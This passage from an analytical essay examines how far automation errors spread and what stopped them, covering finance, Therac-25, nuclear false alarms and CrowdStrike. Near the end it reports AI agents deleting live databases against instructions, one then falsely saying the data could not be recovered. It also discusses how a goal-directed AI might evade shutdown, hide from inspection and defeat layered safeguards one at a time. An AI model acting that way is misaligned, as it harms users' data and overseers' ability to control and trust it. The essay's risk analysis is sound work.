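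Many of the experts also knew that the model was flawed. In *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, MacKenzie and Spears (2013) report that five modellers at banks and other financial firms gave them an opinion of the Gaussian copula before the crisis, and four of the opinions were negative. Two of these critics had made important contributions to the model. The fifth modeller came closest to defending it but admitted that it underestimated extreme events.

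Their main complaint was that the model couldn't match market prices with a single correlation, r. The formula has only one r for a pool of loans, so the same r should explain the market price of every tranche. But modellers always needed a higher correlation for the most senior tranche than for the middle ones. They adjusted the figure for each tranche until the prices came out right, although this contradicted the model. One of them called it an "elaborate interpolation" rather than a model.

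They kept using it for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. A trader could count the expected profit of a ten-year deal towards this year's results, and so towards a bonus, but only if the bank's accountants accepted the valuation, and accountants preferred a model that everybody used. Risk controllers might block a trade if the trader's model differed too much from theirs. Because nearly everyone used the same model with similar inputs, it also predicted fairly well what other traders would pay. Alternatives appeared in the later 2000s, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank, a small participant in the market, that had adopted a particular rival.

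In *Recipe for Disaster*, the magazine article that made Li's formula notorious, Salmon (2009) said that people had largely ignored warnings about the formula's limitations because it was making them so much money. According to MacKenzie and Spears, the modellers did not ignore the warnings, and some even gave them, but no individual could abandon the model without losing out. Expert knowledge of a flaw therefore does little to contain the harm if everyone has to use the same flawed system to do business with each other.

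This evidence is limited as a case against counting 2008 as automation error. There were few early interviews, and the modellers worked mainly on pools of company debt, so their doubts don't show that investors in mortgage CDOs had any. The biggest banks seem to have believed in what they sold, because Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept many of the most senior CDO tranches and suffered some of the greatest losses. A bank that thought its triple-A securities were junk would have sold them all. Staff collected their bonuses years before shareholders took the losses, which could have given them a reason to keep securities they doubted, but their future bonuses also depended on the bank surviving.

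The part of the crisis that involved the mortgages themselves was not an honest error. Executives at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, recognised that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences" and went on making them. Financial firms sampled the loans they were buying, found that a significant share didn't meet the required standards, and sold securities based on them without telling investors about the defects. No value of r could have produced a reliable rating from such information. Better models would have prevented this part of the crisis only if they had led investors to refuse the securities.

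The models only partly meet the remaining condition, which is about prevention. The commission said the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies", but it might have happened without their mistake about correlation, because agencies under commercial pressure might have found other grounds for generous ratings. Still, a correlation of 0.3 would have made it very hard to rate so much BBB material triple-A. CDO managers were buying nearly all the BBB tranches at the height of the boom, and without them lenders would have had less money to lend and less reason to push risky loans. The 2008 crisis therefore seems to have been partly an automation error, though it also needed bad lending, heavy borrowing and weak supervision.

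### A coding error at Moody's

Two smaller failures in finance involved plain mistakes in computer models. The SEC (2010) investigated one at Moody's involving constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs). These securities promised investors about two percentage points more than a safe rate of interest, and earned the money by insuring other investors against defaults by companies. Moody's wrote its first model for them in 2006, and by the end of the year it had rated securities from twelve CPDO issuers.

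In January 2007, an analyst in New York who was investigating why Moody's model gave different results from an investment bank's found a coding error. The error had made the results for eleven of the issuers between 1.5 and 3.5 notches too high. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as the step from Aaa (Moody's triple-A) to Aa1. The securities had a combined face value of just under $1 billion.

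The discovery is a good argument for using a variety of models. It happened because the bank had its own model. If the bank had copied Moody's code, the two results would have agreed. In the mortgage market, the results of similar models agreed for years.

Moody's corrected the code in February 2007 but did not change the ratings. One member of the rating committee had written of preferring to minimise the effect on the ratings rather than allow "even … the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". In April the committee voted against any downgrade, partly to protect the firm's reputation. When Moody's began to downgrade the securities in January 2008, it blamed market conditions. The public did not learn of the bug until May 2008, when the *Financial Times* reported it from internal documents. Moody's later dismissed three managers. The SEC did not bring a fraud case because it was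 unsure whether American law applied to decisions made in France and Britain.

The bug in Moody's code began as an honest error, but after January 2007 the wrong ratings were deliberate. The error lasted another year because people wanted to hide it, so this case also counts against the premise that nothing works to keep honest errors hidden.

### A spreadsheet at JPMorgan

The other mistake was at JPMorgan Chase. Its chief investment office built up a very large position in credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The bank monitored such positions using value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but its worst days. For example, a daily value at risk of $100 million might mean that the bank expected to lose more than that on only one day in 20.

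Calleam reports that a new version of the calculation ran on spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to another. According to Forensic Legibility, a formula for measuring how much a rate had changed divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the formula should have divided the change of 2 by the average, 5, to get 40 percent. Instead, it divided by the sum, 10, and got 20 percent. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the mistake halved every change and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

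JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion in May 2012. The position was too large to sell easily, so the loss grew to more than $6.2 billion over the first nine months of the year, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) noted that the bank's own report gave the spreadsheet only part of the blame. The traders chose the position, and the spreadsheet made it look less dangerous. A correct figure might have led managers to stop them sooner, but nobody can say how much that would have saved.

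It is also unclear whether the error was honest. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which summarises a Senate investigation, says the analyst who built the model worked for the traders, was under pressure to finish it and had never built one before. Forensic Legibility says people disputed whether somebody had manipulated the figure. Dividing by a sum is an easy mistake to make, but if a mistake had doubled the measured risk, the traders would probably have looked for it straight away.

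### The record with and without 2008

These two errors are much easier to recognise as automation errors than the ratings of mortgage securities, and they did far less damage. The two differences may be related. Anyone who compares two models or reads the formula can find a bug in one firm's code, but an error in an assumption that the whole market shares can grow for years, partly because so many people earn money from it.

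| How 2008 counts | Largest financial loss in the record |
|---|---|
| not at all | around $10 billion, the highest estimate for the 2003 blackout |
| partly | up to $542 billion, the losses on CDOs by 2009 |
| wholly | trillions of dollars |

The losses on CDOs are a reasonable upper limit for the partial count, because CDO ratings depended most on the correlation assumption. Some of those losses came from bad lending that even an accurate correlation estimate would not have revealed. But if the assumption caused even a tenth of them, that would be about $54 billion, more than five times the cost of the blackout. Whether 2008 counts at all therefore matters more than the exact share. The total would probably have been higher if governments had not rescued so many banks. Because one case is so much larger than the others, the average of past losses is a poor guide to the size of the next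 one.

Counting the 2008 crisis makes much less difference when disasters are measured by deaths. The recession probably contributed to some deaths, such as suicides, but any estimate of how many were due to a correlation assumption would be guesswork. Among these cases, the two 737 MAX crashes still have the largest death toll that investigators can trace to an automation error.

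## What stopped the damage in each case

Regulators ended the 737 MAX crashes by grounding the fleet. Nothing in the flight-control software would have ended them, since one bad sensor could have triggered the same behavior on any later flight. Critics of the locality argument think past errors stayed small because of their surroundings, so they expect that something outside the system stopped the damage in the other cases too. If errors naturally stay small, at least some of these errors should have stopped by themselves.

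### Seven kinds of limit

The cases involved seven kinds of containment mechanism:

- physical limits, such as the number of seats in an airliner
- money or targets running out, as when a firm can't pay for more trades or an agency has billed everyone in its files
- automatic cut-offs, such as relays on power lines
- operators, who notice a problem and switch something off
- withdrawal by a regulator
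- courts and the press, which can force an institution to admit an error
- public rescue, in which a government pays to stop losses from spreading.

Most cases involved several of these, but the table lists only what finally stopped the damage from growing.

| Case | Time until stopped | What stopped it | Designed in advance? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | 20 months from the first overdose | regulators had the maker end routine use | yes, though the American regulator could only recommend it | no |
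| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | staff stopped the router | no, Knight had no procedure | no, but investors rescued the firm |
| 2003 blackout | 2 hours from the alarm failure, 6 minutes from the start of the cascade | relays split the grid | partly, since relays mainly protect equipment | power returned within days, but people had died |
| Flash crash | 13 minutes for futures, under half an hour for most shares | a five-second pause, then returning buyers | yes for futures, no for single shares | mostly |
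| 737 MAX | 135 days from the first crash | regulators grounded the fleet | yes | no |
| Benefit decisions and Horizon | 22 months to about 20 years | courts, press and politicians | only as general institutions | partly, through refunds and compensation |
| 2008 ratings | years | buyers withdrew and governments rescued banks | mostly no | partly, at public expense |

The selling program in the flash crash came closest to being an error that stopped by itself, since it ended when it had sold all 75,000 contracts. But prices were already recovering by then, so this didn't end the crash. Knight's old trading code once had a similar limit, a counter of traded shares, but had lost it years earlier. Some other errors were rare because they occurred only under certain conditions. One Therac-25 fault needed a fast typist, and the MAX needed a faulty sensor. This slowed the harm but would never have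 ended it.

In the blackout, nobody chose where the damage would stop. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that relays and natural weak points separated the northeast from the rest of the eastern grid, without any action by operators. Long lines generally disconnected first because their relays were more likely to react to a surge as if it were a short circuit. The Task Force also simulated special equipment for splitting the grid in an emergency and concluded that it would not have worked that day.

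The locality argument is compatible with the view that these errors were easier to stop because no adversary was behind them. Knight's staff had no plan and made the problem worse, but they could eventually stop the router because it did nothing to evade them. An attacker inside Knight's systems might have moved to another server. The lack of an adversary therefore helped, but someone or something else still had to stop the error.

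### Rate, time and exposure

A simple model shows how the different limits work:

damage ≈ rate of harm × time until stopped

The damage also can't exceed the exposure. For example, a tank that leaks 10 litres an hour would lose 50 litres in five hours, but only 40 if it started with 40.

Physical limits and shortages of money or targets restrict how much is exposed to an error. Cut-offs, operators, regulators and courts shorten the time it continues. A public rescue stops one bank's losses from bringing down other banks, and moves some of the cost to taxpayers.

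In 45 minutes, Knight made $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of short sales, for a total of $6.65 billion in gross positions, or about $148 million a minute. At that rate, it would have accumulated about $58 billion over a full 390-minute trading day.

Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its positions. At that rate, positions of $58 billion would have produced a loss of about $4 billion. Even the actual loss pushed the firm "to the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's owners could lose no more than the firm's capital, but the total damage could have been larger, because once the firm ran out of money, further losses would have fallen on its lenders and trading partners.

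The $58 billion illustrates how much depended on somebody stopping the router that morning. It is not a forecast, because the rate would not have stayed the same. The rate could have risen, since Knight's attempted repair had spread the fault from one server to all eight. It could also have fallen to zero if other firms had refused to trade with Knight or an exchange had disconnected it.

A working limit could have stopped Knight's trading much sooner. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but it couldn't stop orders, and at the average rate the positions passed it in less than a second. The SEC notes that one of Knight's trading groups already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies. The router had a control on prices, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 that caused the trouble. Even a rule to disconnect any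 system whose behavior staff couldn't explain within ten minutes would have left Knight with about $1.5 billion of positions and, at the same 7 percent loss rate, a loss of about $100 million.

The model is less accurate for tightly coupled systems, where damage speeds up as it spreads. In the first 4 minutes and 42 seconds of the 2003 cascade, 29 generating units shut down, about one every ten seconds. Another 50 shut down in the next 6.6 seconds, more than seven a second. The remaining 431 followed after the northeast had separated from the rest of the grid. A cut-off just before the shutdowns sped up would therefore have prevented about 94 percent of them, even though most of the cascade's duration had already passed. In a cascade, a cut-off that comes slightly too late can prevent almost none of the damage.

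### What each limit needs in order to work

Each kind of limit depends on conditions that an AI system might not meet.

| Limit | Does the error have to be slow? | Does it need few copies? | Does it need another way to do the work? | Does the harm have to be visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | no | yes | no | no |
| Money or targets running out | no | yes | no | no |
| Automatic cut-offs | no | no | usually | no, but an instrument must detect it |
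| Operators | yes | it helps | usually | yes |
| Regulators | yes | it helps | yes | yes |
| Courts and the press | yes | no | usually | yes, and victims must be able to prove it |
| Public rescue | yes | no | no | yes |

Physical limits are the most reliable safeguard because they work even if nobody knows there is an error. But they apply to each copy of a machine separately. If a machine can treat only one patient at a time, a thousand copies of it can still hurt a thousand people at once. Software is easy to copy, so this protection is easily lost.

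Automatic cut-offs are fast enough for almost any error, but people often override them or switch them off. Operators could override a Therac-25 pause with one key. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), which presents a medical physicist's account, lists the machine's failure to shut down permanently among the causes of two deaths. Uber had disabled the factory-installed automatic braking on a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, according to Embedded Artistry's list of software accidents.

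A cut-off can also protect one thing at the expense of another. During the blackout, power stations disconnected themselves to avoid damage, which left less electricity for everyone else and made the blackout larger. The Task Force found that some did so in conditions that didn't justify it. Other disconnections were not coordinated with load-shedding, the automatic disconnection of some customers to keep the rest supplied, and so made it less effective. But disconnecting also kept the generators in good condition, so engineers could use them to restore power more easily afterwards.

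Even a successful cut-off may have worked by luck. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two American market regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in the flash crash, but warned that five seconds might not be enough if major news caused a large fall. In 2010 the sellers were mostly reacting to one another, so a short interruption was enough for buyers to return. If prices had been falling for a good reason, traders would probably have kept selling after the pause.

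Operators need time and some sign that something is wrong. Leveson thinks it is unrealistic to rely on them to catch errors before an accident, especially if the system doesn't help them. When she reviewed newer safety-critical systems, she was surprised to find that some let operators turn off alarms without showing that they were off. An operator on the next shift would then be in much the same position as the staff in Ohio in 2003, who took the silence of a broken alarm to mean that nothing was wrong.

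A system is also much easier to stop if there is another way to do its work. Airlines could fly other aircraft when regulators grounded the MAX, though they lost money. Stopping the Therac-25 was harder because cancer patients still needed treatment. Leveson and Turner report that in February 1987 the FDA asked the manufacturer to end routine use but allowed an exception for patients whose need outweighed the risk. Hospitals that depended on an AI system for most of their diagnoses might need the same exception for nearly every patient, particularly if their doctors were out of practice at diagnosis.

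A manual alternative can also exist and still fail in an emergency, as trimming by hand did on the Ethiopian flight.

Regulators, courts and the press usually need to see harm before they act. Leveson and Turner write that patients' reactions were the only real sign of how serious the Therac-25's problems were, so regulators couldn't act until people had been hurt. The welfare agencies took even longer to stop because only the victims could see the harm. If an AI system gave slightly bad advice to millions of people, even the victims might not notice. Only physical limits, a shortage of targets or a cut-off built in advance would then be left to stop the damage.

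A public rescue works only if money can repair the harm and the government can afford to pay. In 2008, governments could replace some of the banks' lost capital. Money cannot undo a plane crash or a radiation overdose, although compensation may help the families.

### Limits that people added after failures

People who accept the locality argument can fairly point out that several of these limits exist because of earlier disasters. After a blackout in 1965, the northeastern power companies adopted automatic load-shedding, and by 2003 every region had to be able to cut off at least 25 to 30 percent of its demand this way. American regulators approved pauses in trading of single shares within weeks of the flash crash. These changes are good evidence that institutions learn. They also suggest that past errors did as much damage as they did partly because some protections didn't exist yet.

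The added limits didn't always work. Automatic load-shedding cut off roughly 25,000 megawatts of demand during the 2003 blackout. The company that supplies New York City disconnected more than 40 percent of its demand, but the city still lost power. Another kind of load-shedding, which reacts to low voltage, was optional, and Cleveland and Akron had none. The Task Force thinks this kind might have prevented the whole cascade.

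The most useful limits work even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. An FDA official wrote in an internal memo in February 1987 that the agency couldn't possibly find every way the Therac-25's software might fail. He wasn't convinced that the planned repairs would remove all the "software glitches that could result in serious injury". So the FDA also wanted hardware that would keep the beam off unless the turntable was in the right position, and the manufacturer added a circuit that stopped the beam after one excessive pulse.

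Leveson and Turner report that another FDA official later said he couldn't be certain all the software faults were gone, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic results. Correcting a bug makes one known error rarer, while the added hardware limited the damage from errors that nobody had found. Such limits matter more for AI systems because even their developers often can't say why they produce a particular output.

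Leveson looked back after 30 years and found that many engineers had not kept this lesson. She called the FDA's response to the Therac-25 impressive once it understood the accidents, but thought its later work was weak and focused more on collecting accident reports than on preventing accidents. Machines now usually record what they do, which the Therac-25 hardly did. But in some industries, such as aviation, they record so much that people struggle to find the warning signs before an accident.

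Leveson is most critical of calculated probabilities. She says that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used such a calculation to persuade decision makers that the accident couldn't happen. People often kept believing the number after an accident had shown it was wrong. Her sample includes only accidents, so it can't show how often the calculations were right. But AECL's conduct fits her description closely. It claimed to have improved safety by five orders of magnitude, and after the next overdose it told the hospital that the machine couldn't have caused the injury.

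Leveson's best example of a lesson that lasted is SUBSAFE, the safety programme the US Navy created after losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. It requires safety decisions to rest on facts that people can verify by observation, measurement or testing, not on predicted probabilities. Before the programme, the navy lost a submarine every three years on average. At that rate, it would have lost 18 in the 54 years before Leveson wrote, but it lost none that were in the programme. Other improvements in submarines may explain part of the difference, but it is far too large to be luck.

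The navy ran both the programme and the submarines, an advantage the makers of radiation machines did not have. The lessons of the Therac-25 had to reach competing manufacturers, hospitals and regulators in many countries, none of whom could make all the others follow those lessons. AI developers are closer to the manufacturers' position, because thousands of other organisations decide what to connect the developers' models to.

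## Errors in systems trusted with larger stakes

If damage grows with authority, errors should do more harm in systems that can affect more than most of those in the seven cases could. Computers that watch for nuclear attack are the obvious test, since a wrong answer could in principle kill hundreds of millions of people. The faulty security update of July 2024 is another test, as are AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

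### How the American missile warning system worked

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, collected data from satellites that detected the heat of missile engines and from radars that tracked the missiles. Its computers analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, a backup command post in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and one set of radars also sent their readings directly to these command posts, so duty officers could compare them with NORAD's analysis.

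When a warning needed checking, the duty officers held a conference call. If they still suspected a threat, they could convene a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior people and could put command aircraft in the air. Only a third kind of call brought in the president, and nobody had ever convened one. Two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted 147 calls about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980 in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Only four warnings went as far as a threat assessment conference.

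The computers could raise an alarm, but only people could order a response.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a test. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which accompanies a set of declassified documents, NORAD was running test software, and its simulated attack somehow passed into the live display. Newspapers instead reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how the test data had reached the display.

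During the NORAD false alarm of November 9, 1979, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but showed no attack. Brown says officials dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, but according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight.

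Brown also wrote that no American nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had better access to the facts but also a reason to reassure the president.

The Soviet Union had made much the same mistake 22 months earlier, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing a senior party official how the system worked. He ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and the site reported a missile attack from China to every higher command centre. The alarm ended about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. The Soviet Union kept such errors secret, so the Americans could hardly learn from this one.

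### The chip that turned zeros into twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In 1980, a chip costing about 46 cents failed in the equipment that prepared the messages, and some of the zeros became twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff couldn't see the false numbers the other posts were receiving.

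On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody raised the alert. The error on 3 June lasted much longer. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed the timeline from documents that sometimes disagree:

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200 |
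| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | the Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | the Pentagon's duty officer starts a conference call |
| 2:49 | he upgrades it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | a command aircraft takes off in the Pacific |
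| 2:54 | NORAD formally rules out an attack |
| 2:58 | the last alert ends |

Soon after the first call began, a screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers were implausible and differed from post to post.

The senators say the duty officer upgraded the call to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this much too generous and thinks the officers could have ended the alert far earlier. He thinks they relied too much on the screen and their checklists, even though they could see from the sensors that no attack was under way. He concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

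The first fix also failed. After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to catch the false numbers, then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June, the false numbers appeared again, the new program didn't stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the errors "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. It later changed the format of the messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings.

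The case also weakens the argument that people give authority only to systems that have proved reliable. The GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, had warned the Air Force about serious problems with NORAD's new computers. The Air Force accepted the computers anyway in September 1979, two months before the training-data alarm. In later testimony, summarised in its *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, the GAO said that false warnings had not stopped.

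One false alarm may have come closer to the president than the official reports suggest. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning and told that 2,200 missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places the incident in November 1979, but Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. Both the date and the one-minute margin are uncertain because the story is second-hand.

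### The Soviet satellite alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer analysing satellite data signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The alarm went automatically to higher command centres, apparently as far as the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite centre, could find no fault in the equipment, but the satellites' pictures didn't confirm a launch. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he knew the system was new and not very reliable. He reported the alert as a false alarm. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

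Podvig thinks that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely" even without Petrov, who is often said to have prevented a nuclear war. One reason is that there were three more command centres above Petrov's. If Soviet leaders had believed the alarm, they could have issued a preliminary command, which would have made it possible to transmit a launch order but was not itself an order to launch. They would then have been expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union could wait because it planned on enough of its missiles surviving an attack to retaliate.

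Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, thought Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's view better fits what is known of Soviet procedures. But he admits that the Soviet records are incomplete, and a procedure can't show how leaders would have behaved when frightened.

### Safeguards, or people who kept the final decision

American officials thought the alarms showed that their safeguards worked. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system corrected errors before they could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the false data correctly.

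Others were less reassured. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the officers might have launched bombers, or done something worse, if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or there had been a serious political crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* makes a similar point about errors that happen to coincide. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote of false alarms that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

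I think the safeguards did work, because people had kept the final decision. SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack, so a faulty chip could lead them to start the bombers' engines within two minutes. Senior officers and civilians would have had to make many more decisions before the bombers were sent to attack. The errors therefore had about as much effect as people's standing orders allowed. After June 1980, SAC told its duty officer to check NORAD's warnings against the sensors first under most conditions, which reduced the computer's authority without changing the computer.

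The direct sensor readings mattered as much as the people, because without them the people would have had little to check the screens against. Podvig asks what would have happened if the officers had seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of a few random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its conclusion. A convincing assessment would also lack the absurdities that helped show the numbers were false.

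In 1960, an American radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for a missile attack. Neither that false alarm nor any since has led to a launch. By the rule of thumb for trials without failures, 66 years without a launch would still be consistent with up to about a 4.5 percent chance each year that a false alarm causes one. That is an upper limit, not an estimate, but the record is too short to show that the safeguards are as reliable as they need to be.

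### One update to 8.5 million computers

The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it can catch intruders who hide from ordinary programs. Windows can usually close an ordinary program that fails and keep running, but a failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

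On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a file that its Falcon security software would use to recognise new kinds of attack. The file required 21 pieces of information, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because of a bug. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon itself, but CrowdStrike sent files of this kind to everyone at once.

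CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it, but did little for those that already had it. Falcon loads early in startup, so many of the affected computers crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download a correction. Although the error had spread automatically, staff often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and on encrypted machines they first needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike said that about 99 percent of its Windows customers' machines were back online ten days later.

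Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Parametrix benefits if outages look expensive, but its estimate leaves out smaller firms and most of the rest of the world. Delta Air Lines claimed a loss of about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, so it had a reason to estimate high. CrowdStrike, which had the opposite incentive, blamed Delta for the airline's slow recovery.

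If Parametrix's estimate is roughly right, one file cost about as much as the 2003 blackout. The damage could have been worse, because software with this access can also destroy data, and repairing a computer that won't start is much easier than recovering records that had no backup. This supports Williams and Yampolskiy's point that accidents usually do much less damage than a hostile person could with the same access.

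### AI agents that deleted data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent had write access, meaning it could change or delete data as well as read it. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he did. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

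A more serious loss came in early 2026, when Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website. The agent ran a command that deleted the school's live systems, along with two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the data, still had a copy and restored it in about a day.

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon had let the company's own agent, Kiro, make changes to a service that customers use to track their spending. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the service's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption in part of China. Amazon called this a user error because an engineer had broader permissions than intended. But delegating the work to Kiro meant giving it broad permissions, so Amazon's explanation supports the view that the damage depended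 on the agent's authority.

All three errors were small compared with CrowdStrike's, and the two deletions of customer data were reversible because a copy survived. Grigorev's case came closest to permanent loss because the agent could delete the ordinary backups as well as the data. A backup is much weaker protection against an agent's errors if the agent can also delete the backup.

In February 2026, Anthropic published some of the more direct measurements of how much authority people give such agents. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. This can catch errors that unfold slowly, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can react.

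Anthropic also estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible, or 8,000 in every million. The figures are only a rough guide to how much firms delegate, because Anthropic sells these agents, used its own AI to classify their actions, and may not have typical customers.

### Stakes and authority

The nuclear systems had by far the greatest stakes but did almost no direct damage, because their computers couldn't launch anything. CrowdStrike's file did billions of dollars of damage because it acted on millions of computers before anybody could object. A large error therefore requires both high stakes and software that can act without approval. This fits the limited-delegation argument better than the idea that honest errors naturally stay small.

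These cases are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to show how quickly damage grows as software gets more authority. The agent cases are also a biased sample, because the press reports failures such as a deleted database but not the many tasks that finish without incident, so counting them can't show whether agents make such mistakes more or less often than people with the same permissions.

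Evidence is missing on software that makes the final decision when the stakes are enormous. The Soviet Union came closest to building such a system. In the 1980s, its planners discussed letting a reserve command post order a launch automatically if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with Soviet leaders. Podvig reports that the idea never won enough support among those leaders and that the system never ran in that mode.

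## Whether a software bug and a goal-directed AI failure differ in kind

Knight Capital's router stayed off once staff finally stopped it. Some people who fear advanced AI therefore think we can learn almost nothing about the main danger from past software failures. They expect that danger to come from goal-directed systems, which might look for a way around whatever stops them. Others reply that old software already pursued targets in a crude way, so the difference is only one of degree.

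### The case for a difference in kind

An ordinary program follows its instructions, even foolish ones. In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares this to a classroom exercise in which students explain how to make a peanut butter sandwich and teaching assistants follow their instructions word for word. If nobody mentions opening the jar, an assistant may rub the bread against the lid. But the assistant won't try to stop a student from correcting the instructions, and neither will an ordinary program.

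Soares expects very capable AI to differ from ordinary software. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he argues that any long project runs into unforeseen obstacles, so a system can finish it only by repeatedly finding new ways to the same end. He says that a system "wants" an outcome if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside the system. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A person trying to switch off such a system would be another obstacle for it to overcome.

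Soares also claims that the system may pursue a different outcome from the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans came to want things like good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. He admits that he argues even less for this claim than for the first. The case depends on it, because a system that persistently pursued exactly what its makers wanted would mostly be useful.

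If Soares is right on both points, three kinds of behaviour could undo the limits that contained past errors.

| What the system might do | Effect on the damage | Past evidence that would lose its value |
|---|---|---|
| find another route when blocked | harm starts again after people think they have stopped it | cases that a cut-off or an operator ended |
| hide from inspection | people take longer to notice | long periods without an incident |
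| acquire money, access or copies of itself | the exposure grows | cases that stayed small because the software could reach little |

The first of these also changes the odds of getting past the five independent safeguards imagined earlier, each of which stops nine attempts in ten. An accidental error gets past all five about once in 100,000 times. A system that could work on one safeguard at a time until it got through would need an average of ten attempts for each, or 50 in all. *AI safety mindset* compares AI safety to computer security for a similar reason, because designers in both fields have to expect something clever to find the flaw they missed.

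### Yampolskiy on having one chance

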